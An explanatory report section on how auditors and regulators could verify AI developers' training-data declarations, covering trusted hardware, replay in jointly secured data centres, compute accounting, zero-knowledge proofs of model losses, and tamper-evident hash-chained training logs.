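Some checks don't require giving the auditor the model's weights. The memorization test uses only the model's losses, and the auditor can confirm the order of the data from hashes. A developer could run the test on its own machines and report the losses. But a dishonest developer could report false numbers or run a different model, so the auditor needs some assurance that the results are genuine.

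*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to provide this assurance. One is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that hides what it is processing and certifies which program it ran. The other is a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. Checking the proof usually takes much less computation than repeating the original work.

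Both show that a certain program turned a certain input into a certain output, but not that the developer was honest about the training data. A chip might correctly certify that it trained a model on a declared file, but the developer could have trained the same model on another file the day before.

### Replay in a data centre both sides trust

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could check each other's AI projects without exposing them. One proposal is to repeat parts of the declared work in a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides have inspected and physically secured. The developer would send the cluster the encrypted weights, code and data for the chosen parts. Ideally, only the verdict on whether the results matched would leave the cluster.

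Replay can't reveal training that the developer never declared, so Baker and colleagues combine it with a tally of all the computing done in a data centre. Sensors such as power meters would estimate this total, and inspectors would compare it with what the developer declared. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declared work accounts for 7 million, the inspectors would have to ask what the chips did in the other 200,000.

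This would help uncover a large secret training run, but not a small one. Fine-tuning the smaller Olmo 3 model on 640,000 tokens would take roughly a ten-millionth of the computing used to pre-train it, which is too little for a power meter to detect.

Another proposal would give an outside device, a network tap, access to gradients during training. The tap would copy the traffic between processors and check that it fits the declared work. Because it could check every step, it might be more likely to detect an undeclared batch than an auditor who replays a few segments months later. It would also be a serious security risk, since whoever controlled it could collect the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues want both sides to vet the devices thoroughly and restrict what they can do.

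Most of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues say that trusted clusters, suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures still have to be built. They also call for tests that can detect code and data designed to fool a partial replay. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes mutually trusted computing infrastructure as "a tall order" and estimates that most of the methods it covers need years of research. According to the same paper, today's AI chips, some of which already offer trusted execution environments, may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

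They are still fairly optimistic, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for a new kind of chip. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology either. A domestic regulator would have an easier task than a treaty inspector, because it could supervise a replay in the developer's own data centre, and the developer would have less reason to fear that the regulator was working for a competitor. However, the regulator would have to make sure that the developer hadn't tampered with the machines.

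### Proving a result without showing the model

A cryptographic proof could in principle remove the need for a trusted data centre. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an audit, the ideal statement would be that the developer trained this model with exactly these data and this procedure.

Proving every step of a large training run is currently far too slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of the image network VGG-11. At that rate, proving the 1.4 million steps of the smaller Olmo 3 model would take about 40 years, and each of those steps involves vastly more computation than a VGG-11 step.

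Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove the result of a test on the finished model instead. First, the auditor and the developer agree on what to measure, such as the loss. The developer then publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, much as a hash fixes a file. The auditor chooses the test passages only after that, because a developer that knew them earlier could train the model on them before committing to the weights. Finally, the developer runs the model on the passages and proves that it reported the result correctly.

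Producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times are for passages of 512 tokens and are sums of the times for the model's main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately.

*zkLLMPoT* proves nothing about how the developer trained the model, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge "proof of training". Different datasets can lead to the same weights, and a proof about those weights would be the same whichever dataset the developer used. For example, an auditor could learn that a model performs well on medical questions, but not whether the developer trained it on declared textbooks or undeclared patient records.

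The method could still be useful for checking a declaration, because the memorization test needs only losses. A developer could commit to each checkpoint when saving it and later prove the model's losses on passages the auditor picked from the declared data. Liang and colleagues suggest proving the loss on a single text as a sign of memorization, but they don't apply this to a whole training record.

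The proofs would take a lot of computation, but not an unreasonable amount. Choi and colleagues tested about 5 million tokens per segment, or roughly 9,800 passages of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds per passage, the proofs for one checkpoint of the model with 13 billion weights would take about 15 days on the same hardware, though several machines could share the work.

Precision might be a bigger problem, because the proofs use a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole-number values. In the GPT-2 test, memorization changed the loss by only about 0.06, so the rounding would have to change the losses by much less than that, or by the same amount for used and unused passages. The proofs also hide only the weights, so the developer would still have to show the auditor the test passages, which include some of its training data.

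### Records and assessments during training

All of these checks work better if the developer prepares for them before training starts. The cheapest preparation is a log of the data that nobody can alter afterwards. One way to build such a log is to add an entry after every training step:

new entry = hash(previous entry, hash of this batch)

Each entry depends on all the earlier ones, so changing the batch recorded for step 500 would change every entry from step 500 onwards. If the developer sends the latest entry to a regulator every day, the developer can't rewrite the log later without being detected. The regulator couldn't read the training data from the log. At 32 bytes per entry, the complete log for the smaller Olmo 3 model would take about 45 megabytes.

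A log like this could also cover reinforcement learning, because the developer can add each batch as soon as the model has produced it.

The log alone would show only that the developer hadn't changed its account of the training data. A dishonest developer could log one batch and train on another, so an auditor would still have to replay some segments or test for memorization to connect the log to the weights. Alternatively, the hardware could keep the record. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that would log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis, but they warn that this poses unsolved technical problems and that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

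There is a good case for bringing in outside assessors during a training run instead of after it ends. The checkpoints, software and hardware are still available then, which makes an accurate replay much easier. Traces of the data are also stronger, since they fade as training goes on. Assessors who were present from the beginning could also confirm the starting weights, which would close the gap that replay leaves before the first checkpoint.

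A developer could pass the assessment and then fine-tune the model on undeclared data before releasing it. To rule this out, the assessors would need to confirm that the released weights match the last checkpoint they examined, or repeat the checks on any later training.

The cost depends heavily on the method. Keeping the log would cost almost nothing. The memorization check and the replay of a few segments would need only a small fraction of the computing used for training. Exact replay is much harder to justify on cost because it slows down training. An audit would also involve salaries, storage and perhaps delays to the developer's work.

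Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose secrets, slow innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it. Partly for these reasons, they would limit it to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. That would spare small companies and most researchers, but it would also exempt most small fine-tuning runs, whose gradients reveal the most about their data. A few thousand private records could be enough for such a run.
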